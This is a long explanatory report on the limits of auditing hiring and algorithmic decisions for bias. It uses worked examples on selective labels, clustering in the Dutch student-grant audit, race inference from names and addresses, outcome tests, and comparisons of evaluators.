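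Bohren and colleagues also asked real hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs. When résumés with typically Black and typically white names had similar work experience, the difference in ratings was small and not significant. When the Black applicants had the more limited experience that earlier discrimination would have left them with, their ratings were about 20% of a standard deviation lower than the white applicants'. The managers knew what had caused the difference in experience. An auditor who held experience constant would have missed nearly all of this gap.

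A well-known case from US health care shows that a biased model can pass a check for bias outside the laboratory too. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes an algorithm that predicted medical costs equally well for Black and White patients, yet produced results that were biased against Black patients. The bias arose because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Researchers found it because they could compare the scores with how sick the patients were. Most hiring records contain no comparable measure to check scores against.

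It is easy to make the same mistake with the usual fairness measures. Many of them compare a model's predictions with the "true" labels, and *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that papers often admit these labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) warns that some measures can therefore lead practitioners to believe a biased model is fair.

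### The people whom the employer turned down

Employers observe later job performance only for the people they hire, so it can't settle whether the interviewers were right. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) first set out this problem, using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would come back only if the judge releases them.

Hiring records show only one kind of mistake. A bad hire eventually gets a poor review, but when an employer rejects a good applicant, that person goes to work somewhere else and the mistake never appears in the file.

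If the employer hired all 80 people it invited and measured their performance perfectly, all 80 would do well in both worlds, because interviewers gave strong ratings only to able people. The 20 able women whom interviewers may have overlooked are all among the rejected. The performance data would show only that at least 20 of the 100 women and at least 60 of the 200 men were able, so the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 100% for women and 30% to 100% for men.

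*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives only partial answers when decision-makers may have seen information missing from the data. Exact answers require the additional assumptions that selected people resemble rejected people with the same recorded data and that everyone had some chance of selection.

Li and colleagues made the first of these assumptions to estimate how rejected applicants would have done. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants of some kind, that person's result counts twenty times. The assumption is fairly plausible for the firm they studied because recruiters worked from standardized forms, though recruiters saw the name of each university while the researchers had only broad categories. It would be much harder to defend for decisions made after an interview. Weighting also cannot help with a kind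 of applicant the employer always rejects. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when decision-makers saw nothing beyond the recorded data.

#### How a higher bar can flatter a group

Selective labels can even make the group that an employer mistreats look better than the others. Suppose that men and women with the same qualifications are equally able. In each group, a third would succeed in the job 90% of the time, a third 60% and a third 30%. Recruiters can tell these three levels apart in conversation but write nothing down. They hire the top two-thirds of the men but only the top third of the women. The hired women then succeed 90% of the time on average, and the hired men 75%.

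| What the auditor or model treats as merit | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of success, all applicants (not in the record) | 60% | 60% |
| Success among the people hired | 75% | 90% |
| Whether the employer hired them | 67% | 33% |
| Success, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 50% | 30% |

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call the pattern in the second row bias reversal. They prove that the more a decision-maker discriminates against a group, the more a model trained on the selected people's outcomes will favor that group. If the label is the decision itself, or if the developer counts rejected people as failures, the model inherits the bias instead.

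The result depends on decision-makers noticing something useful that is missing from the data, and on a fair measure of the outcome. Neither is guaranteed in hiring. Li and colleagues found that applicants passed by strict résumé screeners did no better than those passed by lenient ones, so the screeners were probably not spotting talent that the data missed. If supervisors also underrate women after hiring, the 90% will be too low.

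### The people who never applied

A hiring record also leaves out people who thought applying was pointless. Salem and colleagues note that application rates can differ between groups because people expect an employer to be biased. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would like a job and are equally suitable, but 60 of the women don't apply because they have heard how the firm treats women. If the employer invites 20% of applicants, it invites 20 men and 8 women, and the impact ratio is a perfect 1. An auditor could compare the applicants with the qualified people in the area, but those figures come from outside the record.

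Deterrence can also alter the recorded data of people who do apply. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (Wang, Saillet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discrimination by recruiters from self-censorship by applicants, who may drop out or do worse on a test when reminded of a stereotype about their group. It simulates self-censorship by subtracting a fixed amount from the stereotyped group's scores. If that group is women, an auditor who compared women and men with equal scores would be comparing abler women with less able men, and would underestimate any bias against the women.

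### What auditors can still detect

Defenders of auditing reply that bias in a real company is seldom so uniform. The two worlds match perfectly because the table leaves out who the interviewers were, and most records contain more information than the table does.

Suppose the employer assigned the 300 applicants to ten interviewers at random. Five of them rated 60 of their 100 men and 30 of their 50 women as strong, or 60% of each. The other five also rated 60 of their 100 men as strong, but only 10 of their 50 women, or 20%. The totals are the same as before. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the two groups of women differed that much, so the ratings almost certainly depended on who gave them. This is strong evidence that the ten interviewers were not all measuring the same ability correctly, though it doesn't show which of them were right, since the first five may have overrated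 women.

Such comparisons are possible in practice. The firm that Li and colleagues studied assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners passed more applicants than others. The researchers also found that, among applicants who got an interview, those whom recruiters were most inclined to pick were no more likely to be hired than the rest. Lakkaraju and colleagues also used differences between decision-makers, since the most lenient ones leave the most outcomes to observe.

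The method fails when everyone shares the bias. If all ten interviewers overlook one able woman in three, their ratings will agree, and an auditor may take the agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found a similar limit in an experiment on medical images. Its audit detected label bias without the correct labels, as long as the errors affected only part of the data and stood out from the real pattern in the images. The signal weakened as the bias became more systematic.

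Defenders also argue that a large gap should oblige the employer to explain it, because the employer knows what the interviewers asked. If the women lacked experience of client projects, the employer should be able to produce the interview notes and show that the work requires that experience. In *Griggs*, Duke Power could not show that its jobs required a high school diploma. Sceptics can accept this as a sensible way to decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. But it does not reveal whether discrimination caused the gap, and an honest employer with poor notes may lose.

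A gap is also not always the employer's doing. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) audited speech recognition software in India and found that it seemed to perform differently for urban and rural speakers. The difference disappeared after they paid for careful correction of the reference transcripts. Careless data entry could create a false gap in a hiring record in the same way.

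The table sets out which kinds of bias an auditor can detect with the record alone.

| Kind of bias | Can an auditor detect it from the record? |
|---|---|
| Recruiters treat men and women with the same rating differently | Yes, as a gap within ratings, though an unrecorded reason could explain it |
| Some interviewers mark a group down and others do not | Yes, if the record names them and they saw comparable applicants |
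| Ratings and test scores disagree about a group | The disagreement is visible, but not which of the two is wrong |
| A requirement screens out one group more often | The gap is visible, but its relevance to the job needs other evidence |
| All interviewers underrate a group to the same degree | No, because a real difference in ability would look the same |
| The test and the ratings both understate a group's ability | No, because the two columns support each other |
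| The employer rejects people who would have done well | No, because their performance is missing |
| People stay away because they expect unfair treatment | No, because they have no row |

An auditor who finds no gap should therefore name the column they assumed was unbiased. The record of 300 supports the claim that there was no gap among applicants with the same interview rating, but not the broader claim that there was no bias against women.

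## Do clusters correspond to protected groups?

Bias-aware clustering uses no data on race or sex, so an auditor still has to check whether a flagged cluster contains unusually many people from a protected group. The best evidence on this overlap comes from an audit of student grants in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

Dutch students who lived away from their parents could claim a grant for it, and some claimed it while living at home. Between 2012 and 2023, the agency that pays the grants, known as DUO, used a simple rule to decide whom to suspect. As Holstege and colleagues describe it, the rule gave students points for their age and for the distance to their parents' address, with more points for younger students and, in general, for shorter distances. It then multiplied the points by a factor for the type of education, from 1.2 for the lowest vocational level to 0.8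 for university. A 19-year-old living 7 km from home started with 65 points, which became 78 in the lowest vocational level and 52 at university. The agency treated a score of 60 or more as high risk, so only the vocational student was suspect. (Some students also got extra points that depended on how long they had been living away.)

The rule did not use migration background, but it disadvantaged students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. In 2024, the education minister apologized for indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and announced €61 million in compensation.

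Holstege and colleagues then checked whether clustering would have found the problem. Of the 248,649 students who received the grant in 2014, they excluded 34,050 whose distance from their parents was unknown. They formed clusters on 80% of the remaining 214,599 students and kept 20% for testing. The algorithm used education, age and distance, with a bias metric of 1 for students marked high risk and 0 for everyone else. It produced three clusters.

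| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical students | university, far from parents | higher professional education | vocational, closer to parents |
| Marked high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

The high-risk shares were almost the same among the 42,920 held-out students, and chance could not explain the differences. For the last row, the national statistics office supplied the share of non-European students in each combination of education, age and distance. Students with the same combination always land in the same cluster, so the auditors could calculate an average for each cluster.

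Cluster 3, which was treated worst, thus had the most non-European students, but it only partly matched that group. Based on the cluster sizes and percentages, about 35% of the non-European students were in cluster 3, and most of its members (59%) had a Dutch or European background. An auditor without the statistics office's figures would have seen a cluster of vocational students who lived near their parents, and would have needed outside knowledge to connect it with migration.

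The clusters also understate the gap. If background made no difference within each cluster, the agency would have marked about 28% of non-European students and 18% of the others as high risk, a ratio of about 1.5. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which used the statistics office's counts directly, found that non-European students were 2.0 times as likely to be marked high risk as students of Dutch origin.

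### Why the pattern was easy to find

The auditors clustered students on three columns that the rule also used to score them. The rule gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents, so a cluster of such students was bound to have high scores. As Algorithm Audit points out, the clustering algorithm had no access to the rule's logic, but it had nearly all of the rule's inputs. Two of those inputs were also strong proxies for a non-European background. In the lowest vocational level, 63.3% of students had such a background, compared with 13.2% at university.

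An interviewer, by contrast, sees the applicant's face and hears their voice, and the record may contain no proxy for either. In the record of 300 applicants, for example, clustering on the test band would flag the low-band applicants, because interviewers rated 73% of them as less than strong, compared with 20% in the high band. But women make up one-third of each cluster, so this clustering would not detect the 20-point gap between men's and women's ratings.

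Clustering can therefore find bias against a group only to the extent that the group differs from others in the columns. With two clusters and equal treatment inside each, the gap between women and men is

$$\text{gap} = (q_w - q_m) \cdot d$$

Here $q_w$ and $q_m$ are the shares of all women and all men who are in the flagged cluster, and $d$ is the gap in weak ratings between the clusters. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, suppose women are 70% of the flagged cluster, the one with career gaps, and 40% of the other. Then 43% of all women and 18% of all men are in the flagged cluster, and the 30-point gap between the clusters becomes a gap of about 8 points between women and men. If interviewers also marked women down within each cluster, comparing the clusters would not reveal it.

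The largest disparity in the Dutch case arose at a stage the clustering did not test. After the rule scored the students, officials chose by hand whom to investigate. They selected non-European students 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Even among students the rule had marked high risk, the ratio was 5.5. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and suggests that the work instructions may have caused the disparity, for example by exempting student residences from home visits. The officials' choices are more like a recruiter's decisions than the rule's scores are, but nobody has reported whether clustering would have found the disparity in those choices.

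#### The students with no score

When the auditors removed the students with an unknown distance, they also removed a disproportionate share of non-European students. These students were 22% of everyone with a grant in 2014 but, judging from the figures, about 40% of those removed. The agency more often lacked a parental address for migrants, including refugees, and students whose parental address was missing got a score of zero.

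This mattered even more when the auditors repeated the analysis for 2019. They found two clusters. In one, 46% of students were marked high risk and an estimated 36% were non-European. In the other, the figures were 17% and 14%, so the cluster with more high-risk students again had the larger non-European share. But across all students in 2019, Algorithm Audit found that non-European students were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be marked high risk, with a ratio of 0.9, because so many of them had no score. Among students with a score, the rule did assign more risk to non-European students, so both results are correct. An auditor of hiring data should likewise check which applicants are excluded when software drops rows with blank cells, since applicants with foreign degrees, for example, may have no recorded grade.

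### Disparities that clusters missed

Algorithm Audit's earlier version of the same analysis, with a minimum cluster size of 25,000, also produced three clusters. The worst-treated cluster, in which 53% of students were marked high risk, contained only students in the upper vocational levels. Every student in the lowest level, which had the highest non-European share and the largest factor in the rule, was in one of the other two clusters. K-modes can separate the vocational levels this way because it counts mismatches, so it treats the two levels as no more alike than either is to university.

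The mortgage data are a clearer example of clustering missing a racial disparity. Rathod and colleagues dropped the roughly one-fifth of records that lacked race, sex or ethnicity, so they knew the race of every remaining applicant, and their data show what an auditor without that column would have seen. The auditor would have noticed the heavy-debt cluster's high denial rate, but the debts are an obvious explanation, and Black applicants made up 21% of the cluster, not much more than their 16% share of the whole dataset. In the high-equity cluster, lenders denied Black applicants more than twice as often as white applicants, but the cluster's overall denial rate matched that of the whole dataset, so it would not have attracted attention. A bias-aware algorithm might have split that cluster further, but only using the financial columns.

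The City of Amsterdam reported a more encouraging result from COMPAS, a dataset about software that US courts use to predict reoffending. The cluster with the most errors contained more African-American people than the rest. But the city's comparison of the clusters lists ethnicity as a feature, so the algorithm probably had that data when it formed them, rather than finding the group without it.

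No published test appears to have checked whether bias-aware clusters match protected groups in hiring. The OECD's catalog of AI tools lists one use of Algorithm Audit's package, *Unsupervised bias detection tool*, which is the disinformation classifier. The nearest hiring study, *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), clusters job adverts instead of applicants. It is a résumé audit, so the researchers sent out invented applications and knew which group each one signaled. In one of the four clusters of adverts, four of the five groups compared with the reference group had significantly lower callback rates, by 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points. When the researchers restarted k-means 200 times, the new clusters agreed only moderately with the original ones. The median adjusted Rand index was 0.57, where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

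The evidence that flagged clusters correspond to protected groups consists mainly of one audit of a rule-based score. The auditors already knew about the disparity, and four of the seven work for the organization that makes the tool. The audit shows that clustering can detect bias that works through recorded proxies. There is no evidence on whether clustering can detect bias in interviewers' judgments.

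### Asking the applicants

The simplest alternative is to ask people which protected groups they belong to. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited providers of AI recruitment tools. Its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* suggests sending candidates an optional survey after the recruitment process. One provider it commends added the answers to anonymous profiles and used the profiles without answers as an extra test set.

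Many people do not answer demographic surveys. In the pymetrics data, for example, 60% have no recorded race. A low response rate makes the results less certain, but it does not bias a group's selection rate if selected and rejected members of the group are equally likely to answer. They are unlikely to be if the survey is sent after the decision. Suppose the employer in the 300-applicant example surveys the applicants once they know the outcome. All 80 invited people answer, but only half of the rejected men and a quarter of the rejected women do.

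| | Invited, answered | Rejected, answered | Rate among people who answered | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 70 of 140 | 46% | 30% |
| Women | 20 | 20 of 80 | 50% | 20% |

The survey would show women doing slightly better than men. Asking at the time of application avoids this problem, but some people will withhold their answer because they fear the recruiter will see it. An employer can reduce that fear by having someone outside the hiring team hold the answers.

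Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census data to test a different effect of missing answers. He hid some people's race and sex from methods that correct models for bias, then checked whether the audit still recommended the same method. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, but it changed in 53.8% when he kept all the data and reran the audit with a different seed and sample. This is reassuring about the choice of method but not about the measured gap, because he always calculated the gaps from the complete data.

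### Inferring race from names and addresses

In the United States, analysts often estimate race when they cannot ask. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines Census figures on race by surname and by place of residence.

1. Look up the surname to find the share of people with that name who belong to each racial group, $P(r \mid s)$.
2. Look up the neighborhood to find the share of each group's national population that lives there, $P(g \mid r)$.
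3. Multiply the two for each group and divide by the total:

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

Suppose 60% of the people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. Multiplying the surname and neighborhood figures for each group gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so the applicant has a 73% chance of being Black. A variant of this method also uses first names.

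The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) notes that this assumption can fail when the racial categories are broad. Chinese and Filipino Americans, for instance, have different surnames and may live in different places, but both count as Asian. The Census Bureau publishes race figures only for surnames shared by at least 100 people. *ℓBISG* (2026) explains that for anyone with a rarer name, the estimate relies on the address alone. It proposes comparing the spelling of a rare name with lists of names typical of each group.

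*STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15.1% for BISG among Florida voters, whose race is on record, but the method missed 99% of the people in the category "Other". *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) found that assigning academic authors a race whenever its probability passed a cutoff undercounted Black authors and overcounted white ones.

#### What the errors do to the gap

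Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants. For half of them, the name and address give an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being white. For the other half, the chances are reversed. These probabilities are accurate. Recruiters invite 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants in both halves, so they invite 22% of the first half and 28% of the second.

| Method | White rate | Black rate | Gap | Impact ratio |
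|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 0.67 |
| Assign everyone their likelier race | 28% | 22% | 6 points | 0.79 |
| Count each person in proportion to the probabilities | 26.8% | 23.2% | 3.6 points | 0.87 |

Both estimates understate the gap, and the last one would pass the four-fifths rule. *ℓBISG* cites research showing that probabilities can give unbiased estimates where fixed assignments do not. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* explains that this requires race to make no further difference to the outcome among applicants with the same name and address. If recruiters judged people only by name and address, and invited 22% of everyone in the first half and 28% of everyone in the second, the true gap would be exactly 3.6 points, and the auditor would see the same record. The weighted estimate is therefore correct when recruiters never react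 to race itself, but whether they do is what the audit is supposed to find out.

The distortion can be large. *STRATA* reports that Greenwald and colleagues found errors of up to 43% in measured gaps in small-business loan approvals. It also cites a preprint by Xin and colleagues (2026), which reports that a method that is accurate overall can still shrink the measured gap if its errors mostly place minority applicants in the majority group.

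### What each method costs in privacy

The clearest advantage of clustering is that it creates no new sensitive data. But the Dutch auditors needed such data to interpret their clusters. A statistics office gave them only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld any group smaller than ten people. Holstege and colleagues note that private organizations cannot request these figures, so a Dutch employer that ran the algorithm could not repeat this check.

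*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) discusses related options, such as having a trusted third party collect the traits or using outside statistics to bound the gap. These bounds can be too wide to be useful. If the employer with the 300 applicants knew only that 100 were women and that it had invited 80 people, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

People can decline to state their race in a survey, but inference assigns them one anyway. ICO (2024) found that several providers were inferring candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and that candidates often did not know. The ICO counts an inferred ethnicity as sensitive data even if it is wrong. The providers could estimate only gender, age and ethnicity, and only in broad categories, so they could not check for bias against disabled people. They generally could not show that their estimates were accurate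 enough to mitigate bias effectively. One company let recruiters filter candidates by inferred gender and ethnicity instead of using the estimates to check for bias. Where providers inferred traits from names, the ICO told them to collect accurate information from candidates.

An employer can protect the estimates better than those companies did. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a system for LinkedIn that measures bias with BISG while protecting members' data, but acknowledges that gaps measured with BISG can still be biased. Privacy protection does not change that. An employer that can still ask its applicants is better off surveying them when they apply. Inference is mainly useful for old records, when nobody can ask any more, and the auditor should then report the gap under both assumptions about how recruiters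 behaved.

### The experiment that would settle it

To test whether clusters correspond to protected groups, someone could take hiring data that includes applicants' protected traits and hide those traits from the auditor.

1. A third party removes race, sex and age from the record and keeps them.
2. The auditor chooses the columns, the bias metric, the minimum cluster size and the seeds, and writes them down before seeing any results.
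3. The auditor runs the clustering and hands over a list of flagged clusters, with a guess about which protected group each one contains.
4. The third party restores the traits and measures the actual gaps between groups, overall and inside each cluster.
5. It then compares the share of the disadvantaged group inside the flagged clusters with the share of all applicants there.

If the two shares in step 5 are equal, the clusters contain no information about the group, as in the record of 300. In the Dutch audit they were 35% and 16%. The test should include records with no gap between groups, to see how often the auditor's guesses are false alarms. It should also include records in which the researchers have lowered some ratings, in one version for people with a certain proxy and in another for women regardless of their other columns. Clustering should do well on the first version and badly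 on the second, and the results on real records would indicate which version is closer to how interviewers behave. The third party could check BISG in the same way, by estimating race from names and addresses and comparing the measured gap with the true one.

One company's hiring records would not be enough, because the proxies in them may be missing from another company's. But suitable records exist, and those that Li and colleagues studied include race and gender and are large enough for a first blind test, if the firm agrees to one.

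## Can evidence from outside the record expose biased evaluations?

An auditor who knows applicants' race or sex, from a survey or an estimate, can measure a gap in ratings but cannot tell whether the ratings were right, because a record in which every interviewer shares a bias can look the same as a record with no bias. To tell them apart, the auditor needs evidence that the suspected interviewers did not produce, such as job performance or a second rater's opinion of the same file. Each such source relies on its own assumption, and most require more people than one employer's record contains.

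### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed what is now called the outcome test, which compares how well the selected members of each group later perform. If the women an employer hired do better in the job than the men it hired, the women may have had to meet a higher standard to be hired. In the earlier example of recruiters who set a higher bar for equally able women, the hired women succeeded 90% of the time and the hired men 75%, so the test would correctly point to bias against women.

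Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculated how large a performance gap can appear among selected candidates when evaluators mark up one of two equally able groups and mark down the other. If 10% of candidates are selected, those from the disfavored group have a 34% chance of doing well on average, against 18% for those from the favored group.

The test is attractive because, unlike a regression, it does not require the auditor to know which qualifications recruiters looked at. An employer needs only a list of its hires, each person's group and a fair measure of their performance. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) lists studies that have applied the test to lending, hiring and scientific publishing.

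But the test compares averages, and a hiring threshold affects only the people near it. Suppose an employer hires anyone with at least a 50% chance of succeeding in the job, and judges those chances perfectly. It hires 90 of 300 women and 90 of 300 men.

| | Well above the bar | At the bar | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 80 with a 95% chance | 10 with a 50% chance | 81 of 90 (90%) |
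| Men hired | 60 with a 65% chance | 30 with a 50% chance | 54 of 90 (60%) |

The women faced the same bar as the men, but more of them were far above it, which raised their average. The resulting gap of 30 points has a z of about 4.6, so an auditor would rule out chance and wrongly conclude that women faced a higher bar. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

It can also hide real discrimination. Suppose we swap the men's and women's chances of success, and the employer now requires a 60% chance from women and 50% from men. It hires the 60 women with a 65% chance and rejects the 30 with a 50% chance, but hires 10 men with that same 50% chance. The hired men succeed 90% of the time and the hired women 65%, so the auditor would wrongly report a higher bar for men.

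*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes the same error in lending, where a group's repayment rate averages over borrowers with very different risks. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the error can make the outcome test misleading in real data too.

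### Borderline hires

The solution is to compare only the people who were barely hired. In the table, the borderline women and borderline men both succeed half the time, which is consistent with a single hiring bar for both groups. In the reversed example, the weakest men hired succeed 50% of the time and the weakest women hired succeed 65% of the time, which shows that women faced a higher bar.

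Hiring records don't show who was only just hired, but an auditor can sometimes work it out from differences between recruiters. Suppose the employer randomly assigns 300 women and 300 men to a lenient recruiter who applies the 50% bar, and another 300 of each to a strict recruiter who hires only people well above it.

| | Lenient recruiter | Strict recruiter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 90 | 80 | 10 |
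| Women who succeed | 81 | 76 | 5 |
| Men hired | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Men who succeed | 54 | 39 | 15 |

The lenient recruiter's extra hires are the borderline ones. Their success rate is the extra successes divided by the extra hires,

$$\frac{Y_L - Y_S}{H_L - H_S}$$

where $H$ counts hires, $Y$ counts successes, and $L$ and $S$ stand for the lenient and strict recruiters. It is 5/10 for women and 15/30 for men, or 50% for both, and the auditor never had to know any candidate's chances.

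The calculation is valid only if the two recruiters saw comparable applicants and the lenient one would have hired everyone the strict one did. Recruiters must also affect later success only by deciding whom to hire, so the calculation fails if the lenient recruiter also trains the new hires.

The method also needs a great many applicants. With 300 women per recruiter, the standard error of the women's 50% is nearly 60 points, because a few lucky successes on either side can outweigh a difference of five. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 10,000 women per recruiter. A large employer could pool data from many recruiters over several years, but a small one could not use the method.

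*The Problem of Infra-marginality* proposes another fix, the threshold test, which estimates each group's decision threshold and distribution of risk together. The data contain neither, so the auditor has to assume a shape for the distribution, and the result depends partly on that assumption.

Even a perfect comparison of borderline hires can mislead if interview scores are noisy. Let reliability, $\lambda$, be the share of the variation in scores that reflects real ability. Someone who scores exactly at the bar $\tau$, from a group with average ability $\mu$, has an expected ability of

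$$\lambda\tau + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

Suppose the hiring bar is a score of 70, reliability is 0.5, and the women who applied average 60 and the men 50. Borderline women then have an expected ability of 65 and borderline men 60, even though the interviewers scored everyone fairly and applied the same bar. Arbuzov derives this gap and concludes that a gap alone does not show bias. An employer can estimate reliability by having two interviewers score the same people separately, and should give small gaps less weight if reliability is low.

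### When the performance ratings may be biased too

Both versions of the test need a fair measure of performance, but many employers have only supervisors' opinions. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) examined such opinions at a large North American retail chain. Supervisors graded 29,809 management-track employees from 1 to 3 on both past performance and potential, a forecast of what the person could contribute later.

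Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top grade for performance and 28% less likely to get the top grade for potential. The chain promoted 11.0% of women and 12.6% of men each year, and the potential grades accounted for about half of that gap.

A grade for potential is a forecast, like an interviewer's rating of "strong", so auditors can check it against later performance. Among employees with the same grades for performance and potential, women earned higher performance grades than men the following year, but supervisors continued to give women lower grades for potential.

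That comparison has its own weakness, because about 60% of the men had the lowest grade for potential, and a grade that broad can contain women mostly near its top and men mostly near its bottom. Benson and colleagues therefore also looked at borderline promotions. For each employee, they calculated how often the chain promoted people with the same job title at its other locations that year. When that rate was high, employees were more likely to be promoted, whatever their ability. Among those promoted only because the rate was high, the women later earned higher performance grades than the men.

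Supervisors may still have inflated the women's performance grades, perhaps out of kindness. But employees never saw their grades, so inflating them would not have raised anyone's morale, and a high grade improved a woman's chance of promotion about as much as a man's. Among the chain's sales workers, women also sold about 6% more than men. Sales figures are the best of these checks because they don't depend on a supervisor's opinion, but supervisors did not grade the sales workers.

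Supervisors may set a lower bar for men to keep them from leaving, even without a low opinion of women. Men passed over for promotion at the chain were 32% more likely to leave than usual, and women 12%. Supervisors gave higher grades for potential to people they thought might leave. In the final 2025 version of the study, Benson and colleagues name this strategic retention as a cause alongside stereotyping. An outcome test can show that the bar differed, but it cannot separate these causes.

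Other employers may not have the same pattern. *Gender differences in performance and development potential and resulting impacts on promotions* analyzed 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesale company. Men got higher grades for both performance and potential, but the differences were small or very small, and grades were related to promotion in much the same way for both sexes. Without an independent measure of output, such figures cannot show whether the men did slightly better or their supervisors slightly favored them.

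An employer can copy the method by keeping every interviewer's forecast and comparing it with results that supervisors do not control, such as sales, error rates or production milestones. If hired women outperform hired men with the same forecast, the forecasts probably understate women. Discarding the forecasts may not be the best response, though. When Benson and colleagues simulated promotions that ignored potential grades and sex, the promotion gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.6, but the predicted performance of the people promoted also fell, because the biased grades still contained useful information.

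### Comparing evaluators who saw similar people

Comparing evaluators requires no performance data. As in the example of the ten interviewers, it works best when the employer assigned applicants at random. It can also separate an interviewer's leniency from bias. Suppose each of three interviewers saw 100 men and 50 women:

| Interviewer | Men rated strong | Women rated strong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
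| A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| B | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| C | 60% | 24% | 36 points |

A is much more lenient than B, but both have a 10-point gap between men and women. C is about as lenient toward men as A, but its gap is 26 points larger. Any real difference in ability between the men and women is the same for all three, so it cannot explain the extra 26 points. The 10 points that A and B share could still reflect either ability or a common bias.

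The extra 26 points are about 2.3 standard errors, which would be weaker evidence than it sounds because the auditor chose C after seeing that C had the largest gap. Gaps are also smaller when an interviewer passes few candidates. An interviewer who rates 5% of men as strong cannot have a gap against women of more than 5 points, so it is fairer to compare interviewers who are about equally lenient.

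Li and colleagues show how to check whether applicants were randomly assigned to screeners. Across 37,662 applications, they tested whether screeners' leniency was related to applicants' race, sex, referral status or possession of a master's degree, and found no relation. An applicant's chances also depended on the luck of which screener they got. After accounting for the job and its location, a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th.

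Comparing managers is much weaker evidence without random assignment. Benson and colleagues found that the gap in potential grades was smaller under female managers, who also gave lower grades to everyone. But employees weren't randomly assigned, so the female managers may have had different kinds of subordinates. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl (2025), in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, report causal evidence that male supervisors favored male bankers and that women benefited from female supervisors. They also report that much of the promotion gap disappeared after a new chief executive arrived.

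Adding more evaluators does little to reduce a bias they share. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their average score is steadier than a single evaluator's but almost as biased. An employer who wants to detect a shared bias should therefore compare evaluators with different training and backgrounds.

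Employers can make these comparisons possible cheaply, by assigning applicants to interviewers at random within each job and recording who gave every rating.

### Scoring old files again without names

Applications from past rounds usually still exist, so an employer can have new people judge them.

1. Draw a random sample of old applications, including successful and rejected ones.
2. Make a second copy of each, without the name, pronouns, photograph and other signs of the applicant's group.
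3. Find raters who took no part in the original decisions, and give one copy to one rater and the other copy to another, at random.
4. Compare the scores of the two copies, separately for men and women.

Suppose raters call 52% of 400 women's applications strong when names are hidden and 40% when names are shown, while they call 60% of men's applications strong either way. The applications are the same and the 12-point drop for women is more than three standard errors, so the raters were reacting to the applicant's sex. With 100 applications from women, the same drop would be only 1.7 standard errors.

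Comparing new raters' scores for copies of the applications with and without names measures bias in the new raters, who may be more or less prejudiced than the original ones. To judge the original decisions, the auditor should compare the original scores with the new scores for the copies without names. Standards may have changed since then, but a change that affects everyone equally will not alter the gap between men and women. If men originally outscored women by 20 points and now outscore them by 8, some of the 12-point difference probably comes from the original raters marking women down.

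Many decisions will change on a second review even if nobody was biased. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees. Arbuzov reports that about half of the papers one committee accepted were not accepted by the other (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). Reversed decisions therefore show bias only if they favor one group. Step 1 includes successful applications because some of them will look worse the second time just by luck, while some rejected ones will look better.

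Having raters reassess applicants' files with the names removed assumes that the files themselves are fair. That is reasonable for a work sample or an exam, but less so for interview notes. If the interviewers in the record of 300 applicants mistook a quiet manner for a lack of ideas, they probably wrote "few ideas", and a rater who reads the notes without a name will agree with them. Recordings or transcripts would be better evidence, although a voice often reveals the speaker's sex.

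### Name-swap experiments

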